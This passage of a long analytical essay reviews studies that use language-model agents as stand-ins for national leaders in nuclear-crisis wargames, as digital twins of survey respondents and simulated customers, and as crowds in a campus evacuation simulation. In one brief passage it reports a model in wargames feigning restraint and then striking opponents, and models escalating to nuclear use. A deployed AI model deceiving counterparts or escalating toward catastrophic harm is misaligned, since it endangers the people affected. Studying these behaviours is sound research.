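League and Dawson got a very different result when they simulated a border crisis between two nuclear states, Red and Blue. Their models described moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu, and at first set their own goals. The two sides carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. The game ended in nuclear use only when the researchers told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms. They ran each version only a few times, so they present the pattern as a hypothesis to test.

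Small technical changes matter too. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) reran a version of the game by Rivera and colleagues with a small model, Mistral-7B. They changed either the temperature, which controls how random the model's wording is, or a few dozen words of a roughly 1,800-word prompt. They ran each version ten times.

| Change | Reduction in average escalation score |
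|---|---|
| Add a summary of research on escalation | 8% |
| Ask the agent to balance its objectives against the risk of a bad reaction | 28% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.5 | 38% |
| Lower the temperature from 1 to 0.01 | 48% |
| Ask the agent to think about de-escalation | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that users can manage escalation with little effort, and that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. This argument is reasonable for models that advise officials, because officials may want cautious advice, but it doesn't apply to models that stand in for officials. If the real leader of a rival country would escalate, an agent told to think about de-escalation is a worse stand-in for that leader. Elbaum and Panter had no human players to compare the models with, so a planner can't use their results to judge which setting is the most realistic.

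An invented example shows how such a setting could determine which plan is chosen. Suppose one plan for an AI attack is to ask a rival government to join in shutting down networks. The loss is 30 if the rival cooperates and 110 if the rival suspects a trick and escalates. With the alternative, hardening systems at home, the loss is 50 either way. The joint shutdown is better if the chance of escalation is below 25 per cent. If the simulated rival escalates in 40 per cent of runs, the average loss from the joint shutdown is 62, and the planners choose hardening. If a sentence about de-escalation cuts that chance by 57 per cent, to about 17 per cent, the average loss falls to about 44, and they choose the joint shutdown. Running more games would make either estimate of the chance more precise but would not show which is more accurate.

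### Where the escalation comes from

Knowing why models escalate could help a planner judge when to trust them. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, attribute the escalation to the training text. The classic works on nuclear strategy are about threats, commitment and resolve, and researchers have written much less about how to end a nuclear crisis peacefully. A model that learned from this literature would have many examples of escalatory reasoning to draw on and few of de-escalatory reasoning. League and Dawson suggest that the objectives in the game are responsible. They also point out that their game, unlike Payne's, used free-form moves, and that they don't know which difference mattered. A menu of moves might encourage escalation because it shows the player nuclear options every turn.

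The existing evidence doesn't settle why models escalate in these games, but it makes some simple answers unlikely. Nuclear use occurred without a menu of actions in League and Dawson's game, so a menu isn't necessary for it. Training text can't be the only cause of escalation in automated games either. Rivera and colleagues cite a 2021 study by J. R. Emery, who found that early wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. Those programs had not learned from strategic literature, and Emery attributed the result to their leaving out the moral and other non-material harms of war. Objectives can't explain why GPT-5.2, Claude and Gemini behaved so differently in the same scenario.

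One result fits the training-text explanation well. GPT-4-Base escalated the most of the models that Rivera and colleagues tested, and it was the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward answers that people prefer. Its behaviour should therefore be closest to the raw training text. But this is a single model, and it played with only the summaries of consequences, without the history of past actions that the others received.

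League and Dawson call for controlled experiments, and the three explanations lead to different predictions. If objectives are the cause, telling a side to win should increase escalation with or without a menu. If menus are the cause, adding one should increase escalation even when the players set their own goals. If training text is the cause, retraining a model on accounts of crises that ended peacefully should reduce escalation in every version of the game. Researchers could test the first two explanations by running several models through all four combinations of objective and move format, which would also show whether these two causes reinforce each other.

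Researchers would need more than a few runs of each setup. Suppose they run two setups three times each, and three of the six games end in nuclear use. Even if the setup makes no difference, all three will fall under the same setup one time in ten. With five runs of each setup and five games ending in nuclear use, that chance falls below one in a hundred. Testing four setups on three models, with 20 runs of each pairing, would take 240 games, which is feasible with language models but hardly possible with cabinet-level players.

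Planners would benefit most from adding a smaller number of games with human players. None of the studies by Payne, League and Dawson, or Elbaum and Panter had people play the same game as the models. If security experts also used nuclear weapons in most of Payne's scenarios, the rules and briefings would largely explain why the models did. If the experts usually conceded or stalled, the models would be poor stand-ins for them in that kind of crisis.

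### Data about models or about leaders?

Panda and Reddie think planners are misusing wargames. They see a wargame as a way to study how people make judgements under pressure, and they value it for the players' reasoning, their interactions and the discussion afterwards. They call treating it as a search for the best strategy a "category error". Games between language models can teach researchers about language models, but very little about a nuclear crisis that people control.

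*Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming* (Cohen, 2026) argues that human players make a game more like a real conflict because they have grudges and favourites, forget things, and think of victory as survival. Cohen says language models lack these traits, and doubts that they will ever replace experts in matrix games, in which players argue for what their moves should achieve.

Designers can imitate some of these traits. Payne's game showed each model only its opponent's last five turns, plus a record of major betrayals that faded gradually. But Cohen points out that nobody knows exactly what leaders forget, so a designer has to guess how fast the memory should fade. A designer can also easily write a grudge into an agent's role, but given the experiment with pacifists and sociopaths, a planner should check that the grudge changes the agent's decisions and not only its tone. The evidence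 doesn't support Cohen's "ever", since tests of existing models can't rule out better ones.

The objection is strongest against using the games to estimate how often something will happen, and weaker against using them to look for weaknesses in a plan. Suppose that in a few of a thousand games, the simulated Chinese leader interprets an American network shutdown as preparation for an attack. Planners can ask experts on China whether the misunderstanding is plausible and, if it is, arrange to warn Beijing before a shutdown. Because the experts' knowledge is independent of the model, planners don't need to believe the frequency, or even that the agent resembles a Chinese leader.

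In Payne's games, GPT-5.2 often held back until a deadline approached and then struck opponents who had learned to expect restraint. A planner could look for the same weakness in any plan that assumes an adversary, human or AI, will stay as cautious as it has been.

This use has limits. A thousand games can produce hundreds of strange failures, and experts have time to examine only some of them. If the agents agree too readily, the games will also not produce the failures that come from quarrels inside a government. If a plan survives every game, planners have learned only that it did not fail with these agents. Ranking plans by how often they fail again depends on how faithfully the agents imitate real leaders. For this reason, some researchers want a safety case, a documented argument that the games are fit for their purpose, before the results inform real plans.

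### Detailed physics still needs human decisions

The US Naval War College's Global 21, the largest wargame in its history, suggests that a more realistic simulated world would not make up for unrealistic players. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, who describe the game, used detailed physical simulations to help adjudicate how forces found and tracked some of the ships.

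Commanders in such games normally give broad orders, but the detailed simulations needed the exact course, speed and formation of ships and the number of weapons in each salvo. Global 21 therefore had a few players act as "Battle Watch" officers, who followed the fighting minute by minute and made these choices within the commanders' orders. Analysts then had to work out which decisions came from the commanders and which from the watch officers.

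Compton and colleagues also warn that designers can end up shaping the game around its simulations. If a simulation takes an hour to run, designers may schedule the turns around it, and if it accepts only certain inputs, they may force the players' decisions into that format. A planner who simulates a shutdown could make the same mistake by modelling the power grid in great detail and reducing its operators to an on/off switch.

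Language models could fill the watch officers' posts cheaply without making the physical simulation any worse. It could still calculate which power stations fail if an operator disconnects a network at five past two. But the exercise would still rely on the language model's guess about whether a real operator would disconnect it then, wait for a second order or telephone a lawyer.

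## Language-model copies of individual people

A plan for responding to an AI attack also depends on millions of people who are neither officials nor engineers. They may have to switch off their home routers, do without card payments for a week, or believe a government warning that contradicts what they read online. The executives in Curi's article worried a great deal about the public, but nobody played the public in Robot Insurgency. A planner could ask a language model to answer as "a 45-year-old nurse from Ohio", but the model would have to invent every other detail about her. Some researchers instead copy real people, so they can check each copy by comparing its answers with the real person's answers to the same questions.

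### Agents built from interviews

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, built agents to simulate 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, following a script that sociologists had written for another project. It asked for their life story and their views on social issues, and made up its own follow-up questions. The average transcript was about 6,500 words. To question an agent, the researchers put that person's whole transcript into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as them.

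The people and their agents then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour. They also took a personality test, played economic games in which the people could win real money, and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later the people did all of this again, because people are inconsistent and no copy can be expected to predict answers that its original gives almost at random. The headline measure, normalised accuracy, allows for this:

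normalised accuracy = (share of answers on which the agent matches the person) / (share on which the person matches their own earlier answers).

Agents matched people's survey answers 68.85 per cent of the time, and people matched their own answers 81.25 per cent of the time when asked again, giving a normalised accuracy of 68.85/81.25 = 0.85. Agents given only a person's age, gender, race and politics had a normalised accuracy of 0.71.

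The interviews clearly helped, but 0.85 does not mean that the agents got 85 per cent of the answers right. They missed nearly one in three. The ratio also doesn't show how well someone could do without knowing anything about the person. Park and colleagues supply that figure in a 2026 revision of the study, which uses a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and drops 27 survey questions that overlapped with the interview:

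| Source of the answers | Match with the person | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The most common answer to each question, for everyone | 59.3% | 0.75 |
| Agent built from the interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 |

A method that treats everyone as identical already scores 0.75. On the raw figures, giving the agent a person's interview closes half the gap between that score and the person's own consistency. Adding the person's answers to other survey questions gains about three more points, closing roughly two-thirds of the gap in total.

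The score can also exceed 1.00. Suppose someone answers a question at random, choosing "agree" 80 per cent of the time and "disagree" 20 per cent. Two of their answers will match 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). An agent that always answers "agree" will be right 80 per cent of the time and score 0.80/0.68 = 1.18. So a score of 0.85 leaves more room for improvement than its distance from 1.00 suggests.

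The ratio doesn't show which answers the agents get wrong, and for a planner this is its most important omission. If 80 per cent of people firmly say yes to a question and every agent says yes, the agents score 0.80 even though none of them gives the minority's answer.

### New questions for the same people

The agents in the studies above answered well-known questionnaires. A team led from Columbia University set a harder test using *Twin-2K-500*, a public collection of more than 2,000 Americans' answers to over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) also reports first tests of "digital twins", language models that each receive one person's answers in the prompt. On questions held back from the prompt, the twins' accuracy was 88 per cent of the people's consistency with their own answers.

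For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people to 19 further studies, which measured 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a particular article or apply for a particular job. Many of the studies were new, so the model could not have been trained on reports of them. The correlation between people and their twins, calculated separately for each outcome, averaged 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that the twins put people in exactly the right order, and 0 would mean that they did no better than chance.

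The twins also varied less than the people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The twins' answers were 74.8 per cent accurate on a scale that gives partial credit for near misses. Twins given only 14 demographic facts scored 74.6 per cent, a model given no information about the person scored 73.4, and random answers scored 62.9. The hundreds of extra answers therefore helped to rank people but hardly brought the twins' answers closer to what any one person said.

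The twins' accuracy of 88 per cent is compatible with their correlation of 0.20, because a twin can be accurate by giving typical answers, while the correlation measures only how well the twins capture differences between people. A planner may care less about individuals than about the average answer, but the twins' averages were also off by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues calculate that the average of ten real people would be about as accurate.

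Part of this weakness comes from how unpredictable people are. When a conventional machine-learning program was given the same background data plus up to 650 people's real answers to the question, its correlation still stayed below 0.29.

Pollsters have found similar problems in ordinary opinion surveys. Pew Research Center's *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026) describes twins of Pew's panel members, run on Claude Opus 4.6. Across nearly 300 questions, the twins' results differed from the real results by an average of 12 percentage points, and the gap averaged over 15 points on about 28 per cent of questions. Only 3 per cent of the twins' answers were "a lot" when the survey asked how much they had heard about data centres, compared with 25 per cent of people's answers.

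### Models trained on people's answers

The newest results suggest that training a model on human answers works better than describing a person in a prompt, at least for familiar questions. For their revision, Park and colleagues measured eight distortions, including too little variety and exaggerated effects in experiments, and used agents given only demographic information as the baseline. Prompts with a person's interview and survey answers closed a median of 53.5 per cent of the gap between the baseline and real people, and a smaller model trained on the participants' answers closed 69 per cent.

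*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a specialised model that can run on a laptop and predicts how answers are distributed across a population instead of copying individuals. On opinion surveys of the kinds it had trained on, about 6.1 per cent of its simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, an error level with that of Claude Opus 5 and 5.5. On new questions, its error was 4.7 per cent, compared with 3.7 and 3.3 per cent for the two general models.

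The advantage of training may not carry over to new questions, such as a planner's questions about an unprecedented attack. The Columbia team also built twins on Centaur, a model trained to predict human behaviour, and those twins did worse than twins built on GPT-4.1. The cause may have been Centaur's older base model or the way the researchers formatted the questions.

### What the copies are good for

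Anthis and colleagues argued in a 2025 position paper that social simulation with language models is a promising research method, and the studies above give that view some support. In the Columbia study, the conventional program needed real answers from about 180 people before it could rank the others as well as the twins did without any. That is an advantage when the event hasn't happened yet and nobody can collect answers. Researchers can also put copies through frightening scenarios that they could not ethically inflict on people.

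The copies may also be able to rank messages. Across the five psychology experiments, the copies with the fullest data exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, but the sizes of the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.92. That is only five experiments, and four had effects that were easy to detect. Still, a planner with fifty draft warnings could reasonably use copies to pick five to test on people.

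The exaggeration matters more when the planner compares a warning with a different kind of measure, such as hardening. If a warning campaign would really raise compliance by 2 points and the agents inflated that about fivefold, the planner would expect 10 points and might fund the campaign instead of hardening.

Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025), a policy brief by the interview team, suggests using such agents to ask how people would react to health messages or to economic and political shocks, but says existing designs are not yet reliable enough. Park and colleagues likewise recommend exploring ideas with agents before collecting human data, and say their findings do not show that agents can replace people. Three of them have since founded Simile, a company that develops simulations of human behaviour, so their caution deserves some weight.

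### From a survey answer to an emergency

None of these studies compares the copies with what people did in an emergency. In the interview study, the closest measure to real action was a set of economic games in which players' choices affected their earnings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the agents with the fullest data missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the group's average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and the people themselves differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. So a method that greatly improved predictions of survey answers did not improve predictions of behaviour in the games. The agents' choices were also closer than people's to those that would earn the most.

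An emergency also changes opinions faster than a model's training data can be updated. Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and 'timely and topical' questions* (2026) found that approval of President Trump fell from 37 to 34 per cent between January and April 2026, while the twins' estimate was 46 per cent both times. The estimates were close for Democrats, whose views had hardly changed, but up to 19 points too high for Republicans, whose views had shifted. After an attack by AI agents, the opinions that matter to a planner would probably be the ones that had just changed.

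Twins can also appear to predict a behaviour when they are repeating published findings about it. The Columbia team tested the default effect, people's tendency to keep whichever option someone has preselected. Twins showed it strongly in a classic published experiment but not in a new one. A plan that relies on households leaving an automatic shut-off enabled depends on this tendency in a setting that no published experiment covers. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) argues more generally that tests on existing data cannot show how twins will respond to future interventions.

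Some of the twins' leanings could bias plans for responding to an AI attack in particular. Peng and colleagues found the twins more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they copy, and more inclined to believe that people are fair and trustworthy. Simulated citizens with these attitudes might stay calmer and cooperate more than real ones, although Peng and colleagues did not test that.

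Even a perfect copy of a person would repeat that person's mistakes about how they would behave. Suppose 90 per cent of people say they would switch off their routers on official advice, but only 60 per cent would do so if they had a sick parent who relied on an internet-connected alarm. The copies would match the 90 per cent figure and score a normalised accuracy of 1, but the planner would still overestimate compliance in that situation by 30 percentage points.

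### When the minority disappears

Many plans work only if almost everyone cooperates. Gruetzemacher warned that a contained AI might leave dormant copies of itself on consumer devices, so a clean-up could fail if a small share of households refused to hand over or wipe their devices. The planner then needs to know how many people hold an unusual view, and language-model copies of people are least reliable for this estimate when they vary less than the real people do.

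As an illustration, suppose each household has some willingness to cooperate, that willingness follows a normal distribution, and that households below a certain point refuse. The simulation gets the average right but the spread wrong. In the revised interview study, the spread of survey answers was 0.70 of the real one for agents that knew only demographics and 0.87 for those with interviews and surveys. If willingness shrank by the same factors, the simulated refusals would be:

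| Refusal point, in real standard deviations below the average | Real households that refuse | Simulated, with 0.87 of the spread | Simulated, with 0.70 of the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 12.5% | 7.7% |
| 1.5 | 6.7% | 4.2% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.2% |

If the clean-up fails once more than 10 per cent refuse, planners using the demographic agents in the top row would approve a plan that fails, while planners using the better agents would correctly reject it. But if the limit is 5 per cent and the true refusal rate is the one in the second row, planners using either kind of agent would approve a failing plan. The proportional error grows as refusal becomes rarer. Simulating more households would not help, because the agents would still produce too few refusers.

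The bias reverses when most people would refuse. The simulated people still agree with each other more than real people would, which hides the minority who would cooperate, and the planner may drop a plan that needed only a few volunteers.

Real tests can show a much greater loss of variety than this table does. Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026) reports that 98 per cent of twins thought China benefits more than the United States from trade between the two countries, when the real figure was 42 per cent. No twin said that "honest" describes Trump very well, although at least a tenth of Americans did. Pew had chosen twins partly because they allow more variation between individuals than a model's overall estimate does.

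A planner could add refusers by hand, but would have to know how many to add, which is what the simulation was supposed to reveal. Making the model's answers more random would widen the spread but put the wrong people in the minority. That matters if refusers live near one another or share a source of news. Agents already distort such patterns because their opinions are too consistent with one another. In the revised interview study, the average correlation between attitudes and political ideology was 0.26 for people, 0.38 for agents with interviews and surveys, and 0.57 for agents with demographics only. A planner using such agents would probably expect refusers to belong mostly to one political camp and aim the warnings at that camp.

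### When agents deal with one another

People in an emergency also respond to one another, so a simulation of the public needs agents that interact. But the best comparisons with real people involve only one simulated person at a time, a customer asking an AI customer-service agent to change an order or a booking. AI developers use such simulated customers to test their products.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, replaced the simulated customers with people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The customer-service agent ran on GPT-4o throughout. The researchers first ran each retail task five times with simulated customers and sorted the tasks by how often the agent succeeded. They then chose three tasks at each of six levels, from no successes to five. For participants in the United States, the comparison came out as follows:

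| Tasks | Agent's success with simulated customers | With real people | Error of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest | 0% | 30.8% | 31 points too low |
| Moderately difficult | 60% | 39.0% | 21 points too high |
| All six levels | 50% | 45.2% | 5 points too high |

The overall figure looks fairly accurate because errors in opposite directions cancel. A planner who saw only that figure might subtract 5 points from every simulated result, which would leave most of the error on the moderately difficult tasks and make the result for the hardest ones slightly less accurate. The same could happen with a simulated public that is too optimistic about some instructions and too pessimistic about others.

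Part of the gap on the hardest tasks comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that completes a task 20 per cent of the time still has about a one in three chance of failing it five times in a row, so some tasks in the 0 per cent group were easier than they looked. This selection effect is the optimizer's curse in reverse, and fresh simulated runs of the chosen tasks would remove it. It explains much less of the gap at 60 per cent, where results were nearer the middle.

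The conversations also failed for different reasons. With real people, the user alone was responsible for 62 per cent of the failures examined, and the agent alone for 24 per cent. The real users misunderstood the task or did only part of it. With simulated customers, the user alone was responsible for 40 per cent and the agent alone for 49 per cent. A planner who relied on simulated citizens might therefore keep improving the official instructions when the real problem was that people followed only some of them.

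*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people. The simulated customers were too cooperative, gave all their information at once and seldom objected to the agent's mistakes. On an index of resemblance to people, the best simulator scored 76, while different groups of people scored about 93 when compared with one another. More capable models were not reliably more human-like. Four models specialised in imitating users or human behaviour scored between 47 and 67, although *UserProxyBench* (2026) cites other studies in which purpose-built user models were more human-like than ordinary assistants. The people in both comparisons were volunteers playing customers, so an anxious traveller with a cancelled flight might differ from the simulators even more.

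These studies don't measure what happens when thousands of such agents influence one another, but a simple example shows how their errors could compound. If 4 per cent of households refuse an order on their own initiative, and each household that refuses, including those persuaded by others, persuades an average of 0.8 more, the total is 4/(1 − 0.8) = 20 per cent, ignoring overlaps. If the simulated households are more agreeable, so that 2 per cent refuse on their own initiative and each refuser persuades an average of 0.5 more, the total is 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4 per cent. The simulated total is then a fifth of the real one, although the initial refusal rate is half the real rate.

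A good survey could correct the share of people who refuse at first. With that share set to 4 per cent, the simulation would give a final figure of 8 per cent, still below the limit of 10 per cent, while refusals among the real public would reach twice that limit. The planner would also have to measure how strongly people influence one another, and questioning individuals or their copies in isolation doesn't measure that.

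Interaction can also reduce errors. If officials visit streets where few households have complied, they will find more refusers than the simulation predicted but will also persuade some of them to comply. Inaccurate agents therefore do less harm to a plan with this kind of feedback than to one that depends on everyone following a single order.

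## A campus evacuation planned with 13,000 simulated people

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes an evacuation simulation that relied on watching how crowds ordinarily leave, since planners can't make a real crowd flee a bomb to test a plan. From May 2024 to August 2025, the three Carnegie Mellon University researchers worked with a university team that prepares for storms, bomb threats and shootings. They simulated the evacuation of the annual graduation ceremony, which fills the university's stadium. The researchers knew of no earlier case in which policymakers had used language-model agents in their decisions.

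### From 100 students online to a full stadium

The researchers spent the first five months interviewing the team about how it worked. They then built the simulation in five versions:

| Team's review | Simulated people | What was new | Team's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | 100 | Students receive lockdown orders and post about them online | Doubted it, because nobody could check it |
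| Early April 2025 | 500 | Students leave a bare rectangle by its corners | Found it too abstract |
| Late April 2025 | 3,000 | Real stadium layout, wheelchair users, eight coordinators, official evacuation message | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| June 2025 | Nearly 13,000 | Families and friends, 50 coordinators | Accepted it as realistic |
| August 2025 | Nearly 13,000 | Storms, bomb threats, an extra exit, other positions for coordinators | Adopted two proposals and began assessing a third |

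The online version simulated how students misread announcements and spread rumours, a problem the team considered urgent. In the simulation, the wording of an announcement affected which students obeyed it. But the team had no access to most of the real conversations, some of which happen in private channels, and one of its directors warned that acting on such results could be dangerous. The researchers then switched to commencement because it happens every year and they could observe it. This made the simulation easier to check, but it no longer addressed misinformation.

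The team's criticisms improved the later versions. When the 500 students all moved at the same speed, one specialist asked about people with disabilities, who might need the exit with a ramp. The team also noticed that the simulation lacked aisles, bottlenecks and the volunteer coordinators who direct the crowd. Li and colleagues call this kind of reaction the "fix-it" response, and they found that seeing a wrong simulation drew out knowledge that direct questions had not.

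The experts' reactions did not reveal the largest gap in the simulation, which the researchers discovered only when they attended the ceremony in May 2025. More than half the people there were relatives and friends, and many students went straight to find them, so the worst congestion formed around the family seating. The version with 3,000 agents had no families, yet the team had found it credible and had already used it in training.

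### What a simulated guest knows and does

In the final version, 2,000 of about 2,900 students bring between one and eight relatives or friends. Another 800 belong to groups of friends, and 128 come alone. Guests therefore make up roughly three-quarters of the simulated crowd, which is consistent with the observation of "more than half" but well above half.

The simulation runs in rounds on a map of 2,400 by 1,200 pixels. When a simulated person is deciding where to go, a language model receives their background, their location, everything within 20 pixels, and the direction and rough distance of all four exits. It also receives their group's chat and the advice of any coordinator nearby. The model then picks one of twelve destinations, which are the four exits and eight places inside the stadium, such as the family areas. It also writes a message to the group, unless the person came alone.

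Fixed rules then move the person. Most people move 24 pixels a round, and people with limited mobility move 16. Crowding slows them down, but the minimum for most people is 6.4 pixels a round, so the crowd can't stop completely. Anyone who gets within 50 pixels of their chosen exit leaves the simulation, and the published rules don't limit how many people can leave at once.

Each coordinator recommends one exit. If someone heading elsewhere comes within 50 pixels, there is a 50 per cent chance each round that their whole group stops to reconsider, however far apart its members are. Someone walking straight past in an uncrowded area stays in range for about three rounds, so the chance of at least one stop is about seven in eight. The language model then decides whether the group follows the advice. The compliance rate therefore depends on both an adjustable setting and the model's decisions,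 so the 50 per cent figure alone would mislead a planner.

All 13,000 agents run on the same few language models, mainly GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, so adding more agents makes the crowding more realistic but not the individual choices.

### What matched the real ceremony

In June 2025, three members of the team compared the simulation with recordings and their own memories of the ceremony. A snapshot of the simulation and a photograph of the real crowd showed congestion in the same area of the running track. Simulated people lingered in the family areas on the east and west sides, as real people had. The simulated and real exits both took around 20 minutes. One director said this match gave the team "some baseline trust".

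These matches are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers had rebuilt the simulation after watching the same ceremony. They had seen students gather around their families, so they added families and let the agents discuss where to go, which is closer to calibration than to validation. The 20-minute match may have a similar problem. The rules give speeds in pixels per round, so someone had to decide how many seconds a round represents. If they chose a figure that made the total come to 20 minutes, the match would not be evidence that the simulation is accurate.

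The congestion on the track is better evidence because it resulted from many separate decisions and the layout of the stadium. But comparing a photograph with a snapshot of the simulation by eye cannot show whether the simulation sent the right number of people to each exit, and a plan to open another exit depends on that number.

A later ceremony would provide a real test. Li and colleagues do not name the university, but if it was their own, Carnegie Mellon, the next ceremony was scheduled for 10 May 2026, with no tickets required and no limit on guests (*Main Commencement Ceremony*, 2026). The crowd could therefore differ in size from the one in 2025. The researchers could finalize the simulation beforehand, enter only the attendance, and compare the predicted flow through each exit with the number of people counted there.

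### From going home to getting out

Even if the simulation matched an ordinary ceremony perfectly, its predictions for an emergency would remain untested. Li and colleagues call their solution a "trust bootstrap", in which trust earned on a routine event extends to events that nobody can observe. This describes how the team came to accept the simulation, but accuracy on a routine event does not guarantee accuracy in an emergency.

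In an emergency, people first have to find out what is happening, which people leaving a ceremony already know. A literature review by the US Federal Highway Administration describes four stages in people's response: defining the situation, making a plan, carrying it out, and looking back to see whether it worked. Watching graduates go home can't show how long the first stage takes, whether people would believe an emergency announcement, or whether students would still look for their parents if they thought there was a bomb.

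The stadium itself can behave differently too. As an invented example, suppose 13,000 people set off for home at a steady rate over 20 minutes, or 650 a minute. Four exits that each let through 200 people a minute could handle them without a queue, and so could four exits that each let through 400. Both models would match the ordinary ceremony. In an emergency, everyone sets off at once and has to queue. The team's main measure was the time until 80 per cent of people are out, which here means 10,400 people. Ignoring walking time, the two models give:

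| | 200 people per exit per minute | 400 people per exit per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ceremony, everyone out | 20 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Emergency, 80% out | 13 minutes | 6.5 minutes |
| Time saved by a fifth exit | 2.6 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| Time saved if coordinators get everyone moving 2 minutes sooner | 2 minutes | 2 minutes |

Whether the fifth exit or the coordinators are the better choice depends on which of the two models is right. The ordinary ceremony can't show which one is right because its crowd never fills the exits.

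Two rules in the actual simulation could bias this comparison. Its crowds always keep moving, so it may understate how badly a bottleneck can delay people, and therefore undervalue an extra exit. It also makes people walk a third faster near a coordinator, to represent the urgency of an official instruction. Stationing coordinators among the crowd therefore speeds up the evacuation partly because the simulation assumes it will. In a real emergency, people might instead stop to ask the coordinators questions.

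Other evacuation simulations that use language models haven't filled this gap either. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), agents described as conscientious or agreeable followed instructions more consistently, while neurotic ones were more prone to panic. A planner could change the result by changing the mix of personalities, and the study leaves comparison with real evacuations to future work. *Hierarchical Generative Agents for Simulating Sequential Human Behavior* (2026) uses survey data on the factors that influence evacuation. That is a better basis than an ordinary exit for guessing who leaves and when, although survey answers can differ from what people do.

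### What the team changed

The simulation's clearest effect was on volunteer training. Before the May ceremony, the team replaced static slides with recordings of the simulation to show coordinators their roles and where to expect people. The recordings came from the version without families, so volunteers may have learned to expect the worst crowding in the wrong places.

The researchers made three proposals in August 2025 based on the emergency simulations, and the team adopted two. One was to train coordinators to guide people both near a threat and far from it, instead of only those nearby. This proposal relied on simulated behaviour in a bomb threat, which nobody had been able to check. The change is cheap and seems unlikely to do much harm, so weak evidence may be enough to justify it.

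The other adopted proposal was to write different procedures for different emergencies and teach them to coordinators. The simulation's calculations probably mattered less for this proposal. In April, while watching a simulated storm evacuation, a team member had pointed out that a bomb threat would be very different. The team's process maps, drawn up with the researchers during the interviews, also treated storms and bomb threats separately already. The simulation may have prompted the team to extend this distinction to volunteers, but a good discussion could have done the same. The team also has limited control over the result, because local police take charge in a bomb threat or shooting.

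The remaining proposal was to open an unused exit in the stadium's northwestern corner. In the simulation, this sped up evacuation, and the team began a formal feasibility study. A specialist then suggested another exit, behind the stage. The researchers simulated it and found it less efficient than the northwestern one, so the team dropped it. Dropping that exit was the decision that depended most directly on the simulation.

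The team's official report on the ceremony praised the work and committed to developing it further. Li and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that anyone is safer. They built the simulation, took part in the meetings and analysed the transcripts themselves, and no second team planned the same event without the simulation.

A comparison with older crowd models would also be useful. Li and colleagues say evaluations should weigh language-model agents against the strengths of traditional agent-based models. The Federal Highway Administration review describes one model in which a barrier near an exit makes people leave more efficiently. If a simple rule-based model gave the two new exits the same ranking, the team could have chosen between them without 13,000 language-model agents.

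### Exploring and forecasting

Li and colleagues say the simulation was useful for exposing unstated knowledge and for trying out ideas that would be costly or impossible to test in reality, with the final judgement left to the team. They do not present it as a forecast, and they warn that people may overlook a simulation's errors as they come to trust it.

The record supports the first of these uses well. The question about the ramp was valuable no matter how inaccurate the simulation's predictions were. So was a director's realisation, while watching the 3,000 students, that coordinators near the exits step in too late because people choose an exit as they leave their seats. The team can check this by watching where people turn at the next ceremony.

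Trying out ideas is harder to separate from forecasting. When the team dropped the exit behind the stage, it relied on a prediction that the other exit would empty the stadium faster. The team needed to know only which exit was faster, not how many minutes each would take, but that ranking can also be wrong, as the invented example shows.

*Human-Simulation Interaction* (2026), a workshop paper on simulations for policy, argues that the way people use a simulation can lead them to treat it as a prediction of the future, even if they don't consciously expect one. It recommends redesigning how people interact with simulations as well as making the models more accurate. *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool that lets policymakers intervene while a simulation is running, read the reasons individual agents give, and compare the outcomes of different choices. Reading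 the reasons may help a planner notice an implausible assumption. But comparing outcomes also makes it tempting to pick the choice with the better simulated result, which means using the simulation as a forecast again.

A planner can distinguish the two uses by asking what would still support a finding if the simulation were wrong. The director's experience would still support the idea about where people choose their exits, and observation could confirm it. Nothing would support the ranking of the two exits until someone measured how many people could pass through each.

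A simulation used to plan a network shutdown, for example, might reveal that nobody has the telephone number of an important exchange. That is a real problem even if the simulation is wrong about other things, but the estimate of how many operators would comply rests on the simulation alone.

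## The simulated population behind Britain's COVID-19 plan of March 2020

In March 2020, British officials used a model of the whole population to help choose a response to COVID-19. The virus was already spreading fast and Britain was testing few people, so planners knew only roughly how contagious and deadly it was. Britain went on to record its deaths in detail, which makes this a rare case in which researchers could compare a large agent-based model with events. The campus team had no real emergency against which to check its simulated crowd.

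Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues at Imperial College London published the model's results on 16 March in *Report 9* (2020). The report compared measures that a government could take before there was a vaccine.

### Seventy million people who follow rules

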